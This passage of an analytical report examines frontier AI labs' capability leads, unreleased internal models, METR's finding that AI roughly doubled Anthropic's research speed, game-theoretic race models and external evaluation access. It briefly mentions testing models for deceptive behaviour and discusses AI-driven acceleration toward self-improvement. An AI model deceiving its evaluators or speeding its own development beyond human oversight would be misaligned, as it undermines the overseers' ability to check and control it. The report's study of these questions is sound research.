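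Larger models still score higher when the method stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-5 in three sizes on one day, and they scored 150.0, 145.8 and 140.9. But if a tenfold increase in size adds about seven points, as in the Llama 3.1 family, then at 15 points a year the frontier gains as much in about six months. A developer that outspends its rivals tenfold and uses the same methods could therefore expect a lead of around half a year, and less if the rivals' methods are better.

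The advantage from greater scale also seems to fade faster than it did after GPT-4. Developers needed up to two years to reach GPT-4's score with a ninth of the computing power. DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5's score in 260 days with a seventh of the computing power. The estimate of GPT-5's computing power is speculative, and DeepSeek did poorly on CAISI's private tests, so the true speed-up is probably smaller than it appears.

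According to 机器之心, Kaplan goes further and says that even a developer that didn't limit its research speed might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations on any single model, less than a third of the estimate for GPT-4.5. Anthropic has a stake in this claim because it is asking lawmakers to lower the 10²⁶ threshold in American AI laws. But the change would bring more of its own models under regulation, so it doesn't obviously have a reason to exaggerate. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but admits that the company can't see their figures. If that is true, Anthropic's lead in early November rested largely on unpublished know-how.

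These figures count only the operations that went into one finished model, not the experiments behind it. A lab with modest training runs may still need an enormous number of chips for those experiments. The table is therefore evidence that leads don't come from large training runs, but much weaker evidence that they don't come from large computing budgets.

### What so few cases can show

GPT-4's lead, which came from scale, lasted 352 days, and the first reasoning models' lead, which came from a new method, lasted 130. But the frontier was also moving faster by late 2024. At the earlier pace of eight points a year, 352 days amount to 7.7 points of progress. At the later pace of 15 points a year, 130 days amount to 5.3 points, and OpenAI's full 194 days in front amount to 8.0, about the same as GPT-4's lead. More companies also had the money and staff to follow in 2024 than in 2023, which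 would have shortened either kind of lead.

Selection bias may also make new methods look like a better bet than they are for a lab choosing between method and scale in advance. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a very large model will usually release it even if it disappoints, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. When a new method disappoints, the researchers drop it and nobody outside hears of it, so the public record includes the failures of scale but mostly the successes of new methods.

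Leads are also hard to classify as one kind or the other. o1 combined a new training method with more computing power for each answer, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of Mythos's lead came from its size. One fairly clean example of each kind isn't enough to establish that either lasts longer. The evidence does count against the idea that a large training run alone still keeps rivals a year behind, as it seemed to in 2023. The one case with clear dates also gives a rough figure of four months for how long a new method stays exclusive after a product shows that it works.

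## How large is the lead in models that have not been released?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, but by September it already had a model that scored higher on the company's own capability index. OpenAI also had an unreleased model when the two companies tied on the ECI in November, so the ranking of their best models may have differed from the public one.

### How long labs hold models back

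Outside commentators tend to guess that a lab holds an update to an existing model for two to six weeks before releasing it, and a model from a new pre-training run for one to three months. Dates are known for only a handful of models, and they don't all mark the same event.

| Model | Earliest known date | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished, August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | about 7 months |
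| o3 | Announced, December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos class | Selected organisations, April 2026 | June 9, 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | about 2 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Partners, September 30, 2026 | October 13, 2026 | 13 days |
| Anthropic's September model | In internal use or testing, September 2026 | None by December 4, 2026 | at least 65 days |

GPT-4's date comes from its system card. For o3, Mythos and Argon, the count starts when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google told outsiders about the models, so staff at those labs had them for longer than the table shows. Two of the five delays exceed the commentators' upper limit of three months, though both are from before 2026, and labs released new models less often then.

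Some internal models never become products. A lab may find a model too expensive to sell and use it to train a smaller one. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the company released a different model, GPT-5, the next month. GPT-5's ECI score therefore understated what OpenAI's models could do in mathematics that summer.

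### What the loss curves show

The loss figures Pachocki published end with an unreleased model from November. 机器之心 gives its loss as 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. In Cotra and Denain's fit, which excludes the unreleased model, OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February. At that rate, the difference of 0.029 is about ten weeks of progress. The rate is uncertain, however. 机器之心 reports METR's range as four to ten times the earlier pace, so the difference could be anywhere from seven weeks to four months of progress.

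OpenAI's chart covers only loss, so it leaves open how capable the internal model is at actual tasks.

Kaplan disclosed more about Anthropic. The charts in that article include capability scores for three internal models. The table lists these scores beside those of the public models, using figures from 机器之心.

| Anthropic model | Date in 2026 | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
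| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Two of the three unreleased models have a lower loss than Fable 5.2. The third, from August, has a loss only 0.001 higher, so Anthropic had a base model nearly as good as Fable 5.2's more than two months before customers could use Fable 5.2.

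The November model, the strongest that Anthropic uses internally, scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's index. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts recent progress on the index at 29 points a year, based on a chart that METR published. At that pace, the lead is about three months. At half that pace, which is closer to Anthropic's rate before late 2025, the lead is almost six months.

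The gap has sometimes been smaller. dprkay noticed that two internal models in METR's chart had the same dates as public ones, and thought each pair were different versions of one pre-trained model. The internal versions scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress. An outsider who used either this gap or the larger one to estimate every model's lead would often be wrong by months.

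These numbers can't establish which company leads in private. Anthropic's unreleased November model scores 9.9 points above OpenAI's public GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's index, but Anthropic has no score for OpenAI's internal model. Anthropic also tested Claude models in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. This may partly explain why Fable 5.2 scores three points above GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's index when Epoch AI has them level, though Epoch AI's public scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

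Anthropic's best internal loss is 5.1% below that of its best public model, and OpenAI's is 3.8% below. The difference between these figures is too small to show which lab's unreleased models are further ahead of its public ones. Even less is known about other labs. Mowshowitz has called on Google and every other frontier lab to publish their losses, and suggests that even figures that can only be compared within one lab would be a useful start.

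### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers can use an unreleased model to build the next one. If this makes them much faster, a small private lead might grow.

METR investigated this between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models without charge. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as calling its access to internal data "unprecedented", but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or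 its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true ratio for capabilities were nearer 1.3 or 3.

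When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons: Anthropic's index may have scored the company's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other labs do.

METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training computing power as a cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, not to messier work.

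Outsiders can't check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states in its opening note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broad conclusions and describe what was missing, so the doubling is a judgment by people who saw the evidence. But they also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and they did not all agree with one another.

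Anthropic's public statements were less informative. In the public version of its August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and it considered a higher overall figure plausible. METR used data in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the leading indicators. The public wording was defensible, but METR judged that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration.

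The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company must judge whether progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and whether AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, in the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already passed it. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. METR's own conclusions, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), are milder. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed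 an early-warning threshold.

In the spring, METR (2026) had already criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of a small sample of staff, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the report's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of other evidence.

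### Could a lead feed on itself?

A lead in unreleased models could reinforce itself, because the lab with the best model can use it as a research assistant to build a better one, and rivals can't buy access to it. Revenue could have a similar effect, since a lab that sells the best model can afford more chips. METR found no shortage of computing power or data that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

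The least certain step in this argument is how much research speeds up when models improve. Anthropic has reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If eight times as much code only doubles the rate of progress, most of the extra code is not improving models, and the next improvement in coding may speed up progress less than the last one did.

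Faster progress also doesn't by itself make a lead last longer. A follower that goes through the same stages as the leader four months later trails by five points if both labs progress at 15 points a year. If both speed up to 29 points a year, it trails by nearly ten points but is still four months behind. The follower falls further behind in time only if it doesn't get the same speed-up when it reaches the same level. That could happen if the leader's advantage comes from secret know-how, or if the follower lacks the chips to run enough AI researchers.

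OpenAI and Anthropic each have a strong internal model to work with, so much of the advantage should cancel out between them. The rest depends on the difference between their unreleased models, and nobody outside the labs knows whether it is large. A lab that is half a year behind and has fewer chips is at greater risk of falling further behind as the leaders' advantage compounds.

Past progress on the ECI gives another reason for doubt. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Because each lab sped up only once, the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it once did. On this account, the acceleration METR measured may simply be Anthropic getting the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after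 OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise attributes the acceleration it found on three of four measures to reasoning models.

This is a serious objection. METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but that doesn't answer the objection, since a lab can learn to use the same compute better. But Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, well before its progress sped up, so nostalgebraist has to assume that the company took most of the year to make reinforcement learning work at scale. METR's view that non-AI factors were important in late 2025 is consistent with both accounts of how the acceleration began, though the two accounts differ on why it continued.

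OpenAI is a cleaner test case because it had already received its boost from reasoning. If AI assistance now doubles the speed of research, OpenAI's progress should accelerate again. By scaling01's estimate, OpenAI was still gaining about 14 points a year on the ECI in mid-2026, which shows no second acceleration. It gained five points in the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, or about 24 a year, but two releases are too few to establish a trend.

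OpenAI's falling pre-training loss is weaker evidence of AI assistance than it looks. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, on computers it had not been fully using. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. With such a catch-up, loss would fall steeply at first and then more slowly.

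Mythos could also have caused a one-off jump in Anthropic's scores. dprkay finds that such a jump, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits Anthropic's data quite well. METR had rejected a jump with no change in slope, but dprkay's version includes a steeper slope, so it still allows for a real, though smaller, speed-up. Todd reviewed the evidence soon after Mythos appeared, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and thought an acceleration led by Anthropic was possible but that it was too early to tell.

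Based on METR's report, AI is probably now speeding up research at Anthropic, but no public evidence yet shows that this has lengthened any lead. Anthropic's five-point lead in November came after a year of faster progress and lasted about eight days.

### Deciding without seeing the rival's model

When developers decide how long to test a model, they have to guess how capable their competitors' unreleased models are. They can draw on job applicants, rumours, customers' remarks and now two loss curves, but they have no common score for comparing the models. In mathematical models of technology races, what competitors know about each other's progress can itself change how much risk they take.

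Researchers can measure the public gap between labs, but if a lab acted on its private position, the public gap is the wrong number to compare with its caution. OpenAI appeared to be five points behind when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, but it knew the model would close most or all of that gap, and by November 22 at the latest it had a better model in reserve. How much competitive pressure its executives felt depended largely on what models they thought Anthropic had. Using the public gap in place of the private one will usually make any real link between close competition and careless releases look weaker than it is, so a weak correlation in public data can't rule out a link.

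Unreleased models also make a release harder to interpret. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, it already had a stronger model. It may have held that model back to do more safety work, because the model cost too much to run, or because it wasn't finished, and each reason would imply something different about the company's caution.

Labs make some of their most consequential decisions before they have a model to release. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models' weights from theft. If Anthropic had not announced the delay, outsiders would have seen only a later launch and might have concluded that the company was falling behind. 机器之心 also reports that Amodei proposed that labs wait for a set period before using a newly trained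 model to speed up AI research.

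## Why would close competition make a developer less careful?

In an early and influential race model, the leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the next team to overtake it, so a smaller lead means a less careful winner. Later models give different results. In some, the most dangerous competitor is a follower slightly behind the leader, and in others two evenly matched firms can restrain each other. When people played a simplified AI race in a 2026 experiment, the best predictor of a risky choice was the rival's previous move.

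### How much care a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids a disaster with probability s, so a team that wins with s = 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one.

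A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The value e is how much the team minds losing. If e = 0, it doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities and that the second team trails the leader by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only with safety below s − D, because it has to make up the whole difference by taking fewer precautions. Winning that way is worth almost s − D to it, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader avoids disaster with probability s and the second team then gets 1 − e. Overtaking therefore pays only if

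s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of D/e, or full safety if its lead, D, is at least e. If it chose a level above D/e, the second team would overtake it. Going below D/e would only add to its own risk, because it would win anyway.

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 or more gives full safety.

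Both teams would be better off if both took full precautions. With the lead of 0.1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the second team's is 0.1. With full precautions, the leader would still win, and they would get 1 and 0.5. But the second team could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.9. The leader would respond with a small cut of its own, and each would keep cutting in response to the other.

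### More teams and more information

To calculate an overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. The table uses their formulas with e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
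| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When everyone's capability is public and µ is 2, the disaster risk rises from about 42% with two teams to 67% with five. With more teams, the top two are usually closer together. Their average gap is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five, so the winner can take less care before it would lose its lead.

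When each team knows only its own capability (the private case), a strong team can expect to win and has little reason to cut corners, so the weak teams take the risks. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is rare when µ is high and rarer still with more teams. This is why five teams are safer than two in the private case with µ = 10. In the public case, a strong team also takes risks if the second-best team is close, however good both are.

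AI labs are nearer to the public case, because leaderboards show each lab how its rivals' released models score. But labs can't see one another's unreleased models, so their situation is also partly private. The careless labs should be the closely matched leaders if labs act mainly on the leaderboards, or those with the weakest models if labs act mainly on what they know about themselves.

### Why D is not a number of months

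In the model, a lead (D) has the same unit as safety, so a lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. Converting a real lead into D therefore requires knowing how much time a lab could save by dropping them all.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If full precautions delay a model by six weeks, D is 2, and the leader can take all of them however much its rival minds losing. If full precautions take a year, D is 0.25, and with e = 0.5 the leader can take only half of them. Nobody knows how long full precautions would take for a frontier model. If that time grows as models become more capable, a three-month lead will allow a smaller share of them each year.

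Using ECI points adds another uncertain conversion, from points into time. The gap between public models can also mislead, as it did in November 2026, when OpenAI had almost finished its response to Anthropic's new model. The D that mattered to the two companies was the gap between the models they could have released, which outsiders can't see.

The 2013 model also assumes a single race with a single prize, which the highest score always wins. AI labs compete again with every release, and one that loses first place has often regained it within weeks. That should make losing any one round less painful, lowering e and leading to more care. The leader is also less certain to win than in the 2013 model. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries racing to build superintelligence, the frontrunner's chance of winning rises gradually with its advantage, and a small lead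 is worth less when the technology is more uncertain.

The formula is useful for thinking about how care changes with a developer's lead, but not for predicting how safe a particular release will be. It implies that care rises with the lead up to some point, then stays flat. If AI labs' leads were all beyond that point, or all far below it, the data would show little connection between lead and care even if the formula were right.

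### Effort in patent races

Economists studied patent races for decades before they turned to AI. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that firms can compete vigorously while they are nearly level, but that the others drop out once one is far enough ahead. A follower stays in only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite to win. If it has none, even a tiny head start can end the race, because both firms can foresee that the follower would eventually have to quit if they both carried on, so it quits at once.

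A follower can have reason to keep competing if research proceeds in stages, so that a breakthrough can put it in front, or if the leader finds out what it is doing only after a delay. Both conditions apply to AI labs, because new methods such as reasoning can be breakthroughs and unreleased models can hide a lab's progress. A lab that is months behind may therefore still have good reason to compete hard.

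*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) and *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) concluded that the leader in an R&D race works harder than the follower, and that both work harder when the gap closes. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found a related pattern in industry data, where innovation first rises with competition and then falls. The paper's explanation is that competition pushes neck-and-neck firms to innovate to escape it, but discourages laggards, which would gain less by catching up. Where competition is already intense, more industries consist of a leader and a laggard, so the discouraging effect is larger.

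Laboratory experiments give mixed support. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that players invested most when tied, less when leading and least when following. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) also found that more competition increased investment by players who were level and reduced it among those who were behind. But in *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), which tested Harris and Vickers's model, leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not have the predicted effect.

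All of these results are about effort, but a lab that works harder is not necessarily less careful. It can release a model earlier without skipping tests by hiring more people and buying more chips. Working harder makes a lab less careful only if faster development and safety work need the same staff, computers or time.

### More competitors

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. They assume that speed and safety compete for each firm's scarce resources. In their model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry as a whole spends more on speed and less on safety.

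In the model discussed in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms keep racing beyond a critical market size even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. However, if one firm can convincingly commit to more caution, its rivals slow down too.

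*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar incentive in a model of three identical labs. The labs pass through a "takeoff", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. When the labs race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. When they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6%.

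The three labs race for two reasons. First, a catastrophe would ruin all of them, but each counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Second, arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, at its rivals' expense. As a result, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes at least 33 times as much danger as the labs would require if they decided together.

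The model's inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the value of arriving early so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The model's own result is how much the labs would slow down under a common rule. The benefit of that rule also depends on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller reduction in percentage points than at 75%.

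Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one cautious firm can achieve. If one lab slows to the level a common rule would set, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, but applying the rule to every lab would reduce it about four times as much. Better safety research also helps less than it should, because labs use some of the added safety to go faster. In Gan's examples, this cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain, and safety audits like those in the White House accord of September 2026 do not change the incentive to race.

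Both models show how the number of competitors can matter, but they show little about the effect of the gap between them. In Gan's model, no lab starts ahead, and Gan lists observable leads among the things the model leaves out. These results therefore support the claim that competition makes AI development more dangerous, but not the claim that a five-point lead is safer than a tie.

### A follower with a chance

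*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology and includes the distance between them. In each period, a state can use the technology or wait to understand it better. If it uses the technology, it can choose a powerful version or a weaker, safer one. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike.

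If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower doesn't risk cutting corners. The danger then rises if it catches up, as in the 2013 model. But if the states are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, the follower cuts corners because it has no other way to win, and the danger falls when it catches up.

Stafford and colleagues compare competing developers to runners near the finish of a race. The runner most tempted to cheat is slightly too far back to win without a shortcut. Runners who are neck and neck can win honestly and would risk losing everything if they were caught cheating, while those far behind have given up.

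The later model reaches a different result from Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model because it makes different assumptions about who acts. In the 2013 model, the follower never wins, but the threat that it might forces the leader to lower its own safety. In the later model, the follower can act first, and a state can also wait, so two evenly matched rivals may both hold off. An AI lab that is a few months behind looks more like the follower in the later model, provided it thinks that releasing early would win it customers or investors. How hostile the labs are to one another also matters, and a company that loses first place for six weeks has much less at stake than a state that fears a rival's weapon.

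### When rivals can respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once and can't react to what the others do, whereas real labs can change their plans every week. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of their maximum speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle.

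In the model's simplest version, the danger per unit of time is constant at λ whenever the leading firm is above that limit. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping to the pace of safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is below this amount, racing pays even for the two firms together, so neither will hold back for long.

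If the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. When λ is above that amount, the leader gains by slowing for a while whatever its rival does, so endless racing can't be an equilibrium. When λ is between the two cutoffs, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

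In the careful equilibrium, the follower races to catch up, and the leader may pause to let it. Once the two are level and safety research has caught up with them, both advance only as fast as safety research does. Firms are therefore careful when they are level, the opposite of what happens in the 2013 model. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by pausing, so it keeps racing to protect its lead.

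Information about a rival also has opposite effects in the two analyses. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing a rival's capability usually adds to the danger, because the leader can respond to a close rival only by cutting its own safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that seeing what a rival is doing makes restraint possible, since each firm knows that if it speeds up, the other will notice and do the same. Hidden models weaken this restraint, because a firm with a long delay between building a model and releasing it can build up a secret lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of danger, restraint therefore lasts only if the delay is short.

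Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), treats stopping as permanent. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, expressed much the same preference in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he answered, "I think so." In the model, if firms learn of each other's decisions immediately, they stop before the technology passes a definite limit. If they learn of them slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that doubts its rival would ever stop may also race on, even though both would rather not.

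AI labs fall between these assumptions and those of the 2013 model. They read each other's system cards and can respond to a rival's release within weeks, which should help them restrain one another. But they can't watch each other's training runs, and a rival may keep a finished model private for months. In these models, firms also restrain one another only if they believe that the danger is large and that it threatens their own profits. A lab that sees little risk in its next model has no reason to hold back, even if it can observe its rival closely.

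### People playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of these ideas on people recruited online. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

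The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players shared it. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

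The preregistered hypotheses failed. People in the 90% group did not choose Unsafe less often than people in the 60% group, and people who were generally more willing to take risks did not choose it more often. The rules may partly explain the first result. One unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win outright against a rival who always plays safe, and even in the 90% group that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback.

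Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rival. When a player was level with their rival and had just played Safe, their odds of choosing unsafe were 80 to 90% higher if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round (p = 0.001 and p = 0.002 in the two most complete models).

The evidence that position mattered is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in a model that included the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048). Without that choice in the model, the effect was slightly smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the coefficients add up to a slightly positive effect of a lead on the odds of an unsafe choice, so being ahead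 did not make them more careful. The paper's title, which describes falling behind as "driving" unsafe development, therefore overstates the evidence.

The researchers found these patterns after the planned tests had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The patterns are also associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game. The experiment always had two players and the same prize, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful without a rival. Choosing Unsafe paid more in every round whatever the other player did, which gave people a reason to choose it even without a race.

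In the experiment, the risk also fell only on the person who took it, whereas in most race models a disaster hurts everyone. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how developers treat risks to themselves, such as a lawsuit or an embarrassing failure, than to how they treat the risk of a catastrophe.

Copying a rival is at least a plausible strategy. When Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which players imitate whoever does best, the winning strategy depended on the maximum risk. At 10%, it was to always play Unsafe. At 60%, it was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. Copying can therefore preserve either caution or carelessness, depending on how the players begin.

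### Three predictions about releases

These models and experiments lead to three predictions about AI labs, which differ in who becomes less careful and when.

**A small gap makes both labs less careful.** On this hypothesis, the leader and the follower both test and disclose less when the gap is small. As it widens, the leader becomes more careful until it can take every precaution it wants. The 2013 model supports this prediction for the leader. Patent-race theory extends it to the follower, but only if extra speed comes at the expense of safety.

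**Falling behind makes the follower less careful.** The leader's releases should stay about as careful as before. The effect on the follower should be strongest when it is behind but could still catch up, and weaker when it is level with the leader or far behind. Stafford and colleagues' model provides the best argument for this, and the experiment provides weak support.

If carelessness spreads by copying, a lab should cut back on testing or disclosure soon after a rival does, whether it is ahead or behind and whatever the size of the gap. Visible restraint should spread in the same way, as it does in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model and, to a smaller extent, in Gan's. The experiment supports this prediction more strongly than it supports the other two.

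More than one of these explanations could be true, and a single case will rarely show which. All three could explain why a lab slightly behind the leader rushed out a model just after the leader rushed out its own. A careless release by a leader with a wide margin would be evidence against the first two, and a follower that kept up its testing after a rival cut back would be evidence against the third.

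## How can the care taken over a release be measured?

The time outside evaluators get to test a model is a clear indicator of how much care went into its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. Few other indicators are as clear, because outsiders can often find out what a developer did before a release but seldom how well, and developers rarely publish some of the most useful dates.

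### From the end of training to release

The number of days between the end of a model's training and its release shows how long the developer had to test the finished model. OpenAI disclosed a gap of about seven months for GPT-4, but developers rarely disclose this information.

Training also has no single end date. Pre-training may finish months before reinforcement learning does, and developers often adjust a model's safeguards until launch. They can test unfinished versions, so a short wait between the end of training and release may follow months of testing. A long wait may have nothing to do with safety, for example if the company lacks the chips to serve the model.

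### Outside testing

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things an outside evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three levels.

At level 1 ("black-box" access), evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. They should also get a version without safety training, to see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Level 2 ("grey-box") lets them train the model further on their own data and see the probability it assigns to each possible next piece of text. Level 3 ("white-box") gives them access to the model's internal calculations. Evaluators also receive more information at each higher level. At level 1, they get such things as the model's standing instructions and a list of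 its safeguards. At that level, the company may tell them only that its own test results don't contradict theirs, as OpenAI once told METR.

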